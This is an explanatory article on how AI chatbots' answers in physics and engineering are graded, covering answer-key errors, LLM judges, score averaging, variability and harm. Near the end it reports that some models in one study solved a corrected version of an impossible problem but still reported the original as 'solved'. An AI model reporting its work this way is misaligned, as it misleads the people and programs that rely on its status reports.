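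Because equivalent formulas can look different, the researchers changed the problems to have numerical answers. One specialist had asked for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a material. The final version also gives the particle's mass and speed and several properties of the material, so the rate can be calculated as a number. Some problems include values that the formula does not need, presumably to avoid giving the formula away. The same method would have settled the dispute about the rope, because both expressions give 0.136 when P is 1.

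The researchers tested five systems, with and without web search:

| System | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The 98% reported for GPT-6 Astra in the paper's abstract represents 49 correct answers out of 50. Each system attempted each problem only once in each condition. If the problems were a random sample, this result would be compatible with a long-run success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. Some of the problems depend on each other. With web search, GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a linked set of four, so it got all four wrong. Without web search it solved all four, which accounts for most of its surprising improvement in that condition.

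GPT-6 Astra failed only the problem whose answer the researchers could not turn into a number, and no other system solved it either. Solvers had to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. The author's equation uses fractional derivatives and a time delay, and many physicists would say that this stretches the term "differential equation". The Yale auditors might have called the problem a benchmark error. The researchers admit that it may seem unfair but think it resembles real work with imprecise data.

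A numerical answer is easy to check but gives little information about the method. The researchers remark that GPT-6 Astra often gets the intermediate physics right too, but they graded only the final answers. They also chose problems in which someone had already decided what to calculate. Their impression from experience is that current systems are still poor at choosing worthwhile problems and at switching to a related one when the original proves too hard. Their benchmark does not test this.

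### When the answer key is wrong

GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several other problems. The researchers asked the specialists who had written these problems to look again, and the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Checked against the corrected solutions, all of GPT-6 Astra's answers to these problems were right.

An HLE-Physics question from the Yale audit shows how small such an error can be. One observer sees four stars with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135° to both. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄), where θᵢⱼ is the angle between stars i and j for the second observer. The stored answer was −√2, which is impossible because a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative.

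To find the right answer, one can use a rule from relativity. Going from one observer to the other multiplies 1 − cos θᵢⱼ by one factor that depends only on star i and another that depends only on star j. The products (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) and (1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄) each involve all four stars once, so both change by the same factor. They are equal for the first observer and must be equal for the second. Rearranging gives

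(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄) = (1 − cos 90°) / (1 − cos 135°) = 1 / (1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2

or about 0.59, which was GPT-5.6-Sol's answer. The reviewer noted that the stored solution contained the right formula and went wrong only in the final arithmetic.

Such slips matter more as models improve. Suppose that 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, that the model's mistakes are unrelated to those in the key, and that two wrong answers never happen to match. The following table compares a model that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 98% of the time:

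| | 60% model | 98% model |
|---|---|---|
| Model and key both right | 57% | 93.1% |
| Model right, key wrong | 3% | 4.9% |
| Model wrong, key right | 38% | 1.9% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 0.1% |
| Share of mismatches in which the model is right | 7% | 71% |

When an answer differs from the answer key, the weaker model is nearly always wrong, but for the stronger model the error is usually in the key. The stronger model scores 93.1%, and a perfect model could score at most 95%.

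An expert who grades a chatbot's answer by comparing it with their own may mark a correct answer down because of their own error. In early 2023, a Delft professor who disagreed with ChatGPT about a Bachelor question was probably right, but a physicist who disagrees with a current model about a well-defined calculation should check their own work before marking the answer down.

Correcting the answer key only where the model disagrees with it misses any mistake that both a specialist and GPT-6 Astra made. Such shared mistakes are more likely because some of the specialists used AI tools to solve their problems. The corrected result of 98% could therefore be slightly too high, and finding out would require checking a sample of the matching answers too.

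### Checks that do not depend on the grader's opinion

An expert who is less accurate than the model can still help verify its answers, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The simplest method is to solve the problem independently. The Yale specialists who reviewed CritPt and CMT-Benchmark were told to outline their own approach before reading the stored solution, which makes it harder to accept a plausible step without thinking. Agreement between two solutions is better evidence when they use different methods, because they are less likely to share a mistake.

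Numerical tests require less skill. A grader can put numbers into two formulas to see whether they agree, or try a limiting case whose answer is obvious. Each test catches only some errors. In the beam example, FL³/(8EI) has the right units and gives zero sag for a beam of zero length, as it should. Neither check would reveal that the factor of 8 is wrong, but simulating the beam in small pieces would.

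A formal proof is written in a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI released one in September 2026 with its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If the software accepts a proof, nobody has to rely on the model's or a referee's judgement of the individual steps. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. For example, software could verify that the bending equation for a cantilever leads to FL³/(3EI), but not that the beam in a particular building is a cantilever.

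None of these methods can determine whether a literature review is balanced or an explanation is clear. For that, researchers still depend on human opinions or on models that imitate those opinions.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge grades an answer to a question, usually by comparing it with a stored answer or a rubric. How much subject knowledge this takes depends on what the judge is given. With a stored answer, it may only need to check that P/(3√6) equals √6P/18. With a rubric, as in FrontierScience and ProfBench, it must determine whether a passage of prose makes a particular point. With neither, it needs enough subject knowledge to tell a good answer from a bad one.

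Ansari and colleagues used a judge with stored answers for their corrected scores, while Chandra and colleagues avoided judges because a judge would be another source of error. Even a judge that recognises every equivalent formula will reject a correct answer if the stored answer is wrong.

To validate a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same answers. They also need to know how often the experts agree with each other. Pairs of physicians in the German clinical study agreed on about 84% of verdicts, so a judge that agreed with a physician that often would do about as well as another physician.

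*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares expert ratings with automatic benchmarks for long answers based on scientific literature. On the project's website, researchers ask a question, receive answers from two models working from the same 30 passages, and vote for one answer, "tie" or "both bad". The published data contain 20,832 votes. The initial participants were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training.

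A second expert from a closely related field judged 400 of the comparisons and agreed with the first expert 82% of the time (kappa 0.76). When experts judged the same pair again after at least two weeks, they made the same choice 94% of the time. This agreement is unusually good for an open-ended task, and training the experts and matching their fields may have helped.

To rank the models, Zhao and colleagues assume that the probability of answer A winning against answer B is

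P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βₐ − β_b + γz)))

where βₐ and β_b are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference between the answers on some feature such as length, and γ is the effect of that feature on the vote. Citations that supported the answer had a positive effect (0.155), and irrelevant or contradictory ones had a negative effect (−0.154). On Search Arena, a similar website for the general public, both kinds had a positive effect (0.29 and 0.27). The researchers had a language model decide which citations were relevant, so the figures depend partly on its judgement. They nevertheless suggest that experts noticed whether a source was relevant, while the public rewarded answers just for having sources. Experts were not immune to length, but its effect was smaller than on a general chatbot site (0.141 against 0.25).

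The researchers then gave 2,000 of these pairs to language models and asked which answer was better. The pairs included no ties, so guessing would have been right half the time. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the experts on 65.1% of pairs (a kappa of about 0.3), and several others did little better than guessing. All the judges date from 2025, and current ones may do much better. But o3 was also the top-ranked model for answering the questions in the same study, so researchers should not assume that a model good at answering scientific questions is also good at grading the answers.

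### An automatic grader that runs the design

Engineering designs give researchers another option, because a program can test whether a design works. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 101 tasks that involve building working models in Simulink, software that engineers use to simulate machines and control systems. The tasks include modelling an electric axle and an aircraft that tilts its rotors. The grader runs each model under several conditions, such as strong wind or a heavy load, and doesn't use an LLM judge.

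A model scores 0 if it is missing, does not run or lacks an essential part. Otherwise, it receives up to six scores v between 0 and 100, for qualities such as accuracy and robustness. The total is a weighted geometric mean:

S = Π vᵢ^wᵢ

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. With two equally weighted scores of 90 and 10, the total is √(90 × 10) = 30, while an ordinary average would be 50. A design therefore cannot easily make up for poor robustness with excellent accuracy.

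Two specialists rated 30 of the models from 1 to 5 without seeing the automatic scores. The rank correlation was 0.94 between the automatic scores and the specialists' average rating, and 0.87 between the two specialists. This difference is unsurprising because an average of two people's ratings is more reliable than one person's.

Part of the high correlation comes from easy cases. Twelve of the 30 models had an automatic score of 0, and an expert can easily see that a model that does not run is worse than one that does. Among the other 18, the correlation was still high, at 0.88. However, all 30 models came from a single run of one agent, and the grader might rank another agent's models less well.

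The study also shows that grading mainly by resemblance to a reference solution can favour designs that fail and mark down designs that work. Specialists sorted 95 models by how similar their structure was to the reference system. Seven of the 39 most similar models scored 0, while two with a very different structure scored 80 and 85.

The specialists examined the diagrams of 31 models that scored at least 70 and found eight of them severely disordered, with overlapping blocks or signal lines that were hard to follow. The simulations could not measure this disorder. A model with such a diagram works, but an engineer who later has to modify it may struggle to understand it.

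### Why a high correlation can hide a serious error

A rank correlation describes how similar two rankings are overall. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of answers and d is the difference between an answer's positions in the two rankings. For 30 answers and a correlation of 0.94, Σd² is about 270. If the differences are spread evenly, a typical answer is three places away from where the experts put it.

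The differences between the two rankings need not be spread evenly. Suppose a program ranks 29 designs in the same order as the experts, except that it puts the experts' 20th-best design in fifth place. That design moves up 15 places and 15 others each move down one, so the sum of the squared differences in rank (Σd²) is 15² + 15 = 240. The correlation is 0.94, close to that in SimuVerity, even though the program ranks a mediocre design among the best.

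A rank correlation does not show whether scores are too high or too low overall. If a program gave every design 30 points too many, the ranking and the correlation would stay the same, but a design that should score 40 would reach a pass mark of 70.

Even a poor automatic judge can rank systems correctly if it grades enough answers. Suppose experts prefer system A to system B in 70% of comparisons, and the judge's choice matches theirs 65% of the time, whichever system they prefer. The judge will then pick A in 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 56% of comparisons. Over 1,000 comparisons the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so A clearly comes out ahead, even though the judge's choice differs from the experts' in about 350 of them.

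More comparisons can make up for an automatic judge's mistakes only if those mistakes do not favour one of the systems. If the judge rates longer answers higher and one system writes longer answers, more comparisons will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Similarly, PHYBench's original grading program rejected some correct formulas, which lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's score more than Gemini's.

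An engineer who wants to use a particular design needs to know how often the grader passes designs that an expert would reject. A correlation does not give this rate, and estimating it takes many more than 30 designs. Even if the specialists had accepted all 18 designs that scored above 0, the true rate of wrongly passed designs could be as high as 15%.

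## What can be inferred from an average rating

Schulze Balhorn and colleagues conclude that experts rated ChatGPT's answers "sufficiently correct to assist students" at Bachelor and Master level. They do not conclude that engineers can safely rely on such answers, and they warn against it, but a reader who sees "mostly correct" in the abstract could easily draw that conclusion. To get from the average to "good enough for students", one has to assume five things:

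1. The scores track the quality of the answers.
2. The questions resemble those that users ask.
3. The mean is the right summary of the scores.
4. One answer per question represents the system.
5. The system stays the same.

To get to "safe for engineers", one also has to know what happens after a wrong answer.

### Whether the scores track quality

*Why you shouldn't fully trust ChatGPT* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 got 52% of programming questions from the website Stack Overflow wrong or partly wrong. Participants often rated the wrong answers highly because the answers were fluent and confident. If the Delft participants had done the same, their average of 3.51 for correctness would mostly reflect ChatGPT's fluency.

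The Delft participants' scores probably separate good answers from bad ones reasonably well. Participants gave the English an average of 4.17, well above their average for correctness, so they did not simply score their impression of the prose. They had also written the questions themselves.

However, "good enough" is a claim about the level of the scores, which is harder to reproduce than their order. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 178 real user requests to a scientific AI service. Three LLM judges scored the results on a scale where 8 out of 10 meant work that a specialist would accept with minor edits. The judges broadly agreed on how to rank the models, though not on which was best. But the number of models that reached 8 was zero, one or two, depending on the judge. Brueckner and colleagues therefore treat the ranking as reproducible and the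 level as a product of how it was measured. Human experts also differ in how strictly they score. The Delft study had no second system to rank ChatGPT against, so its conclusion about students depends entirely on how high its scores were.

### Whether users ask such questions

Real requests are often quite different from the Delft questions. In K-Bench, 70% of requests came with at least one file, whereas the Delft script sent ChatGPT only text. In *Controlling Context*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 hardware and software engineers at a large chip maker about the company's own chatbots. The engineers used them for tasks such as summarising meetings, finding information and writing short pieces of code. Eleven reported trouble with how the tools read documents, such as answers taken from the wrong cell of a table. A study of stand-alone questions is unlikely to reveal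 this problem.

The Delft questions are a better match for students, because lecturers know what their courses cover. Some weaknesses also appear in other kinds of use. Nine of the 17 engineers complained that answers were too generic, and lack of detail was also the most common complaint at Delft.

Readers can adjust the average to their own mix of questions. The average of 3.51 weights each educational level equally. For a student who asks four Bachelor questions for every Master question, the expected rating is 0.8 × 3.76 + 0.2 × 3.35 = 3.68. This adjustment works only for the kinds of question that the study included.

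A correct answer to a typical question may still not help the student. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT about quiz problems. Students who followed correct guidance got the problem wrong in 66 conversations and right in 65. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026) found that chatbot answers could help or hinder students, depending on the task. To show that a chatbot helps students, researchers would need to compare students' results with and without it.

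### Equal averages, different risks

Two chatbots with the same average can be very different to use:

| Score for correctness | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (completely correct) | 0% | 62.5% |
| 4 (mostly correct) | 50% | 0% |
| 3 (partly correct) | 50% | 0% |
| 1 (completely incorrect) | 0% | 37.5% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Chatbot A never gives a perfect answer or a completely incorrect one. Chatbot B usually gives a perfect answer, but more than a third of its answers are completely incorrect. A programmer who can test each answer in seconds will prefer B, but someone who cannot tell B's good answers from its bad ones has more reason to prefer A. The median would not help here, since B's median is 5, a perfect score, despite its incorrect answers.

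Researchers have long disagreed about whether to average such scores. The numbers 1 to 5 stand for ordered categories, and nothing in the rubric makes the step from "partly correct" to "mostly correct" as large as the one from "completely incorrect" to "mostly incorrect". An average treats all the steps as equal. Critics object that choosing different numbers, in the same order, can reverse a comparison. Suppose a firm loses far more from a worthless answer than it gains from a perfect one, and replaces the scores 1 to 5 with −10, −4, 0, 2 and 3. Chatbot A then averages 1 and chatbot B about −1.9. With 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, which might suit the programmer, A averages 2.5 and B 6.25.

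Defenders of averaging reply that such reversals are uncommon in practice and that an average uses more of the data than a median does. They are certainly right about one kind of case. If the five categories have the values v₁ to v₅, the average can be written as

average = v₁ + Σₖ (vₖ − vₖ₋₁) × P(score ≥ k)

where k runs from 2 to 5 and P(score ≥ k) is the share of answers that score k or more. Every step vₖ − vₖ₋₁ is positive. If one chatbot has at least as large a share as the other at every k, its average cannot be lower, whatever values one chooses. In the example, A leads at k = 3 (100% against 62.5%) and B leads at k = 4 (62.5% against 50%), so the result depends on the values.

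Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by publishing how many answers received each score. Schulze Balhorn and colleagues published such a chart for correctness. "Completely incorrect" was the rarest rating at every level, and the most common was "mostly correct" or "partly correct", so ChatGPT resembled chatbot A much more than chatbot B.

### How often an answer was completely incorrect

For many users, the share of very bad answers matters more than the average. Participants rated 37 of the 594 answers "completely incorrect", a share p of 6.2%. If these were independent answers to a random sample of n questions, a 95% interval for the long-run share would be

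(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. This is the Wilson interval, and it runs from about 4.6% to 8.5%.

The answers were not fully independent, because each participant graded three. A severe participant, or one in a field that ChatGPT handled badly, may have condemned more than one. If ratings by the same person have a correlation ρ, m ratings per person carry as much information as

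n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 3 and a correlation of 0.2, the 594 answers count as 424.

Some answers also received no score. Participants marked 8.1% of judgements on scientific skills "not applicable". If the same rate applied to correctness, only about 546 answers received a correctness score, and the share of those that were completely incorrect rises to 6.8%.

| Assumption | 95% interval |
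|---|---|
| 594 independent answers | 4.6–8.5% |
| Correlation of 0.2 within each participant | 4.3–8.9% |
| 48 answers without a score left out | 5.0–9.2% |
| Both adjustments | 4.7–9.7% |

If all 48 unscored answers were completely incorrect, the share would be 14%. That is unlikely, since "not applicable" is a natural choice for an answer that makes no scientific claim, such as a refusal.

None of these figures measures the rate of dangerous answers. The beam answer from the first section, for example, would not count as completely incorrect, because most of it is true.

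### What one answer per question leaves out

Collecting only one answer per question adds little error to a large study's average. If chance typically moves the score of a single answer by 0.8 points, it moves the average of 594 answers by only 0.8/√594, or about 0.03. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which tested knowledge of a method for managing software projects, ran each model through the whole test five times, and each model's highest and lowest totals differed by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. Smaller sets of questions give less stable results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Quantum Mechanics* (2026), the researchers ran each task three times at a temperature of zero and warn that a single run can be off by up to 15 points.

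The quality of a chatbot's answers to the same question can vary even when its average rating is stable. Suppose one chatbot always answers the same 70% of questions correctly and always fails on the rest, while another has a 70% chance of being correct each time it answers a question. Both average 70%, but if five students ask the same randomly chosen question, the probability that all five get a correct answer is 70% with the first chatbot and 0.7⁵, or about 17%, with the second.

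Recent models' answers to engineering problems can still vary from run to run. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave several models 25 difficult mechanics problems three times each. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 every time. GPT-6-Sol, from the same company, solved 24 at least once but only 16 in all three runs, so whether an engineer got a correct answer to the other eight it solved would have depended on chance.

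Practising engineers have also seen older models give inconsistent answers. In a test described in Structure magazine, two researchers at San Diego State University gave GPT-5 sketches of five structures to analyse, with three independent attempts at each. It often went wrong, sometimes on a problem it had solved in another attempt. On one problem it used a different method in each attempt.

The chance of a correct answer can also change sharply with a small change to the problem. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, asked Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model, for the forces at a beam's supports. They moved the load along the beam in steps of one metre and asked each version of the question 500 times. For a single point load on a beam with a support at each end, the model was right 87.1% of the time on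 average. When the beam extended beyond one support and carried two kinds of load, the rate fell below 10% for some positions, so someone who had tested one position once would have learned very little about the others. When the model instead wrote a program to do the calculation and software ran it, more than 99% of results were correct.

Users also phrase the same question differently, which can change whether the answer is correct more often than repeating the same wording does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same wording with answers to different wordings that had the same meaning. In 11 of 12 comparisons, answers were more likely to differ in correctness when the wording changed. On questions about common misconceptions, the small model Qwen-3 8B gave one right and one wrong answer in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording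 and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. The questions covered general knowledge and school mathematics, so the size of the effect may differ for engineering.

Effects on individual questions can cancel out in an average. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times each. Phrasing the prompt as a polite request rather than an order raised the success rate by more than 60 percentage points on one question and lowered it by more than 60 on another. Over the whole set, the difference was negligible.

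The definition of success mattered much more. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o passed about 47% of the questions if it had to be right in most attempts, 36% if it had to be right in at least 90 of 100, and 30% if it had to be right every time. Guessing would get 25% right on average. The relevant figure depends on the use. The 47% figure applies to a student who asks several times and takes the most common answer, but a firm that runs the same calculation unattended every day should expect a figure close to 30%.

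Faghih and colleagues found that which of two models ranks higher can depend on whether a model must answer all five wordings of a question correctly or only one. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, about half switched order between the two criteria.

The problem also occurs outside technical subjects. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but a few changed materially over time.

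### What ages and what lasts

The Delft scores are for versions of ChatGPT from the winter of 2022–23. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) shows how quickly such results become outdated. It cites a test in which GPT-4 answered only 14% of exam questions on statics, the study of forces in structures at rest. The leading models now solve nearly all introductory problems about trusses, the triangulated frames used in roofs and bridges.

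An old average rating is usually a reasonable minimum for the average of newer models, but newer models may do worse on individual questions. When Faghih and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions of the same models on school mathematics, the larger ones were more dependable on 24% of questions and less dependable on 5%. A lecturer who tested a chatbot on a question last year would therefore need to retest it to know how well the current version answers.

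A model's score may not hold on another date or with another form of question, even if the model's name is unchanged. Besides their solvable problems, Yang and Wang wrote 30 that were physically impossible, for example because a beam had to carry more than its collapse load. A model passed if it reported that it could not solve the problem or withheld an answer. Anthropic's Opus 5 passed on 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs. In a new round that started about a day after the first, with the same prompts and reported model name, it passed on 12. Yang and Wang cannot tell whether the company had changed the model or whether its behaviour varies more than the first three runs showed. When they let the model report a problem as "flawed" and name the defect, it passed on all 30.

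The questions, the rubric and the procedure stay useful longer than the average rating. Researchers could put the Delft questions to a current model, but they would need some care because the questions have been public for years and newer models may have seen them in training. Some of the open research questions may also have answers by now.

Experts have become used to chatbots and may now expect more of them, so the original scores would not be a sound baseline. It would be better to mix the old answers, which are also public, with new ones and have experts grade both without labels. If the old answers now averaged 3.1 instead of 3.5 and the new ones 4.4, the improvement would be 1.3 points. Comparing 4.4 with the published 3.5 would give only 0.9.

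### From a wrong answer to harm

Even a current and precise correctness score does not measure safety. The harm from a wrong answer depends on how severe the error is, whether anyone notices it, and what people do with the answer.

Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot about a floor beam that spans 6 metres between two simple supports and carries 15 kilonewtons per metre. The beam must resist a bending moment of wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L the span, or 67.5 kilonewton metres. Here are three wrong answers:

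| Answer (kN·m) | Mistake | Result if the engineer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 675 | Misplaced decimal point | An absurdly heavy beam, which most engineers would question |
| 90 | Load misread as 20 kN per metre | A beam a third stronger than necessary |
| 45 | wL²/12, a formula for beams clamped at both ends | A beam two thirds as strong as necessary |

An expert could reasonably give all three answers a 2 for correctness, but only the last is dangerous, because it looks plausible and the error is on the unsafe side. If the design includes a safety factor of 1.5, the beam may stand, but with no safety margin left.

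For a single type of error, the expected harm is

P(error) × P(nobody notices) × P(someone acts on it) × cost

and a correctness score can inform only the first term. Suppose one chatbot gets 10% of load calculations wrong and a checker catches 95% of the errors. Then 0.5% of the calculations are wrong and go unnoticed. A better chatbot gets only 2% wrong, but the checker has come to trust it and catches only half of its errors, so the figure doubles to 1%. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, warn that high accuracy can have this effect in medicine.

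Some errors are much easier to notice than others. According to *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), students who get automated feedback on statistics exams soon notice when a model rejects "0.30 euros" because the expected answer was "30 cents", but they are much less likely to notice a wrong explanation in convincing language. In one study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and the participant's final answer agreed with it in nine of them.

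Whether anyone notices an error can also depend on who or what reads the answer. Three recent models in Yang and Wang's study failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 cases. In all 12, the reply mentioned the flaw, and in 11 the model solved a corrected version but still reported the original as "solved". An engineer who read the reply could see what had happened, but a program that read only the status would pass the numbers on.

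Wu and colleagues measured severity directly by having specialists rate 4,249 possible actions in 100 medical cases for how much good or harm each would do. Depending on the system, AI advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Even poor advice has to be compared with doing nothing, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

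In a randomised study, 101 physicians managed cases better with AI assistance than with conventional resources. But when using the AI, they often left out valuable recommendations it had made, and they scored lower than many AI systems did alone. The quality of a chatbot's answers therefore does not reliably predict the quality of its users' decisions.

The evidence on engineers is thinner. None of the 17 whom Moss and colleagues interviewed saw inaccuracy as a reason not to use the tools. Chip designers review and test everything, which takes more than half of the development effort. Several engineers also asked for only a few lines of code at a time so they could check each piece. Such checking is the best argument that an imperfect chatbot can be safe. However, the researchers recruited many of the engineers because they used the tools heavily, and anyone who had given up on the tools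 over errors would not have qualified. The interviews also recorded only what engineers said about errors, so they don't show how many got through.

*Assessment of ChatGPT for Engineering Statics Analysis* (2025) applies the same argument to engineering in general, which relies on peer review, simulations, prototypes and safety factors. But these safeguards do not always work. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we're learning from CROSS* describes more than 1,000 published reports from a voluntary scheme for reporting safety problems. Inadequate checking is a recurring theme in the reports, and a faulty load calculation is most dangerous in a firm that already checks too little.

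The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* advises engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior colleague and not to rely on it as an independent checker. For the most demanding checks, it advises the checker not to use a tool based on the same model as the designer's, because both could miss the same errors. If the designer's chatbot uses wL²/12 for the floor beam, a second tool built on the same model may not flag it.

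Researchers could measure the risk by giving practising engineers design tasks and a chatbot whose answers contain a few planted errors, some obvious and some plausible. They would then count the unsafe designs that remained after the firm's normal checks. A control group would show how many unsafe designs engineers produce without the chatbot.
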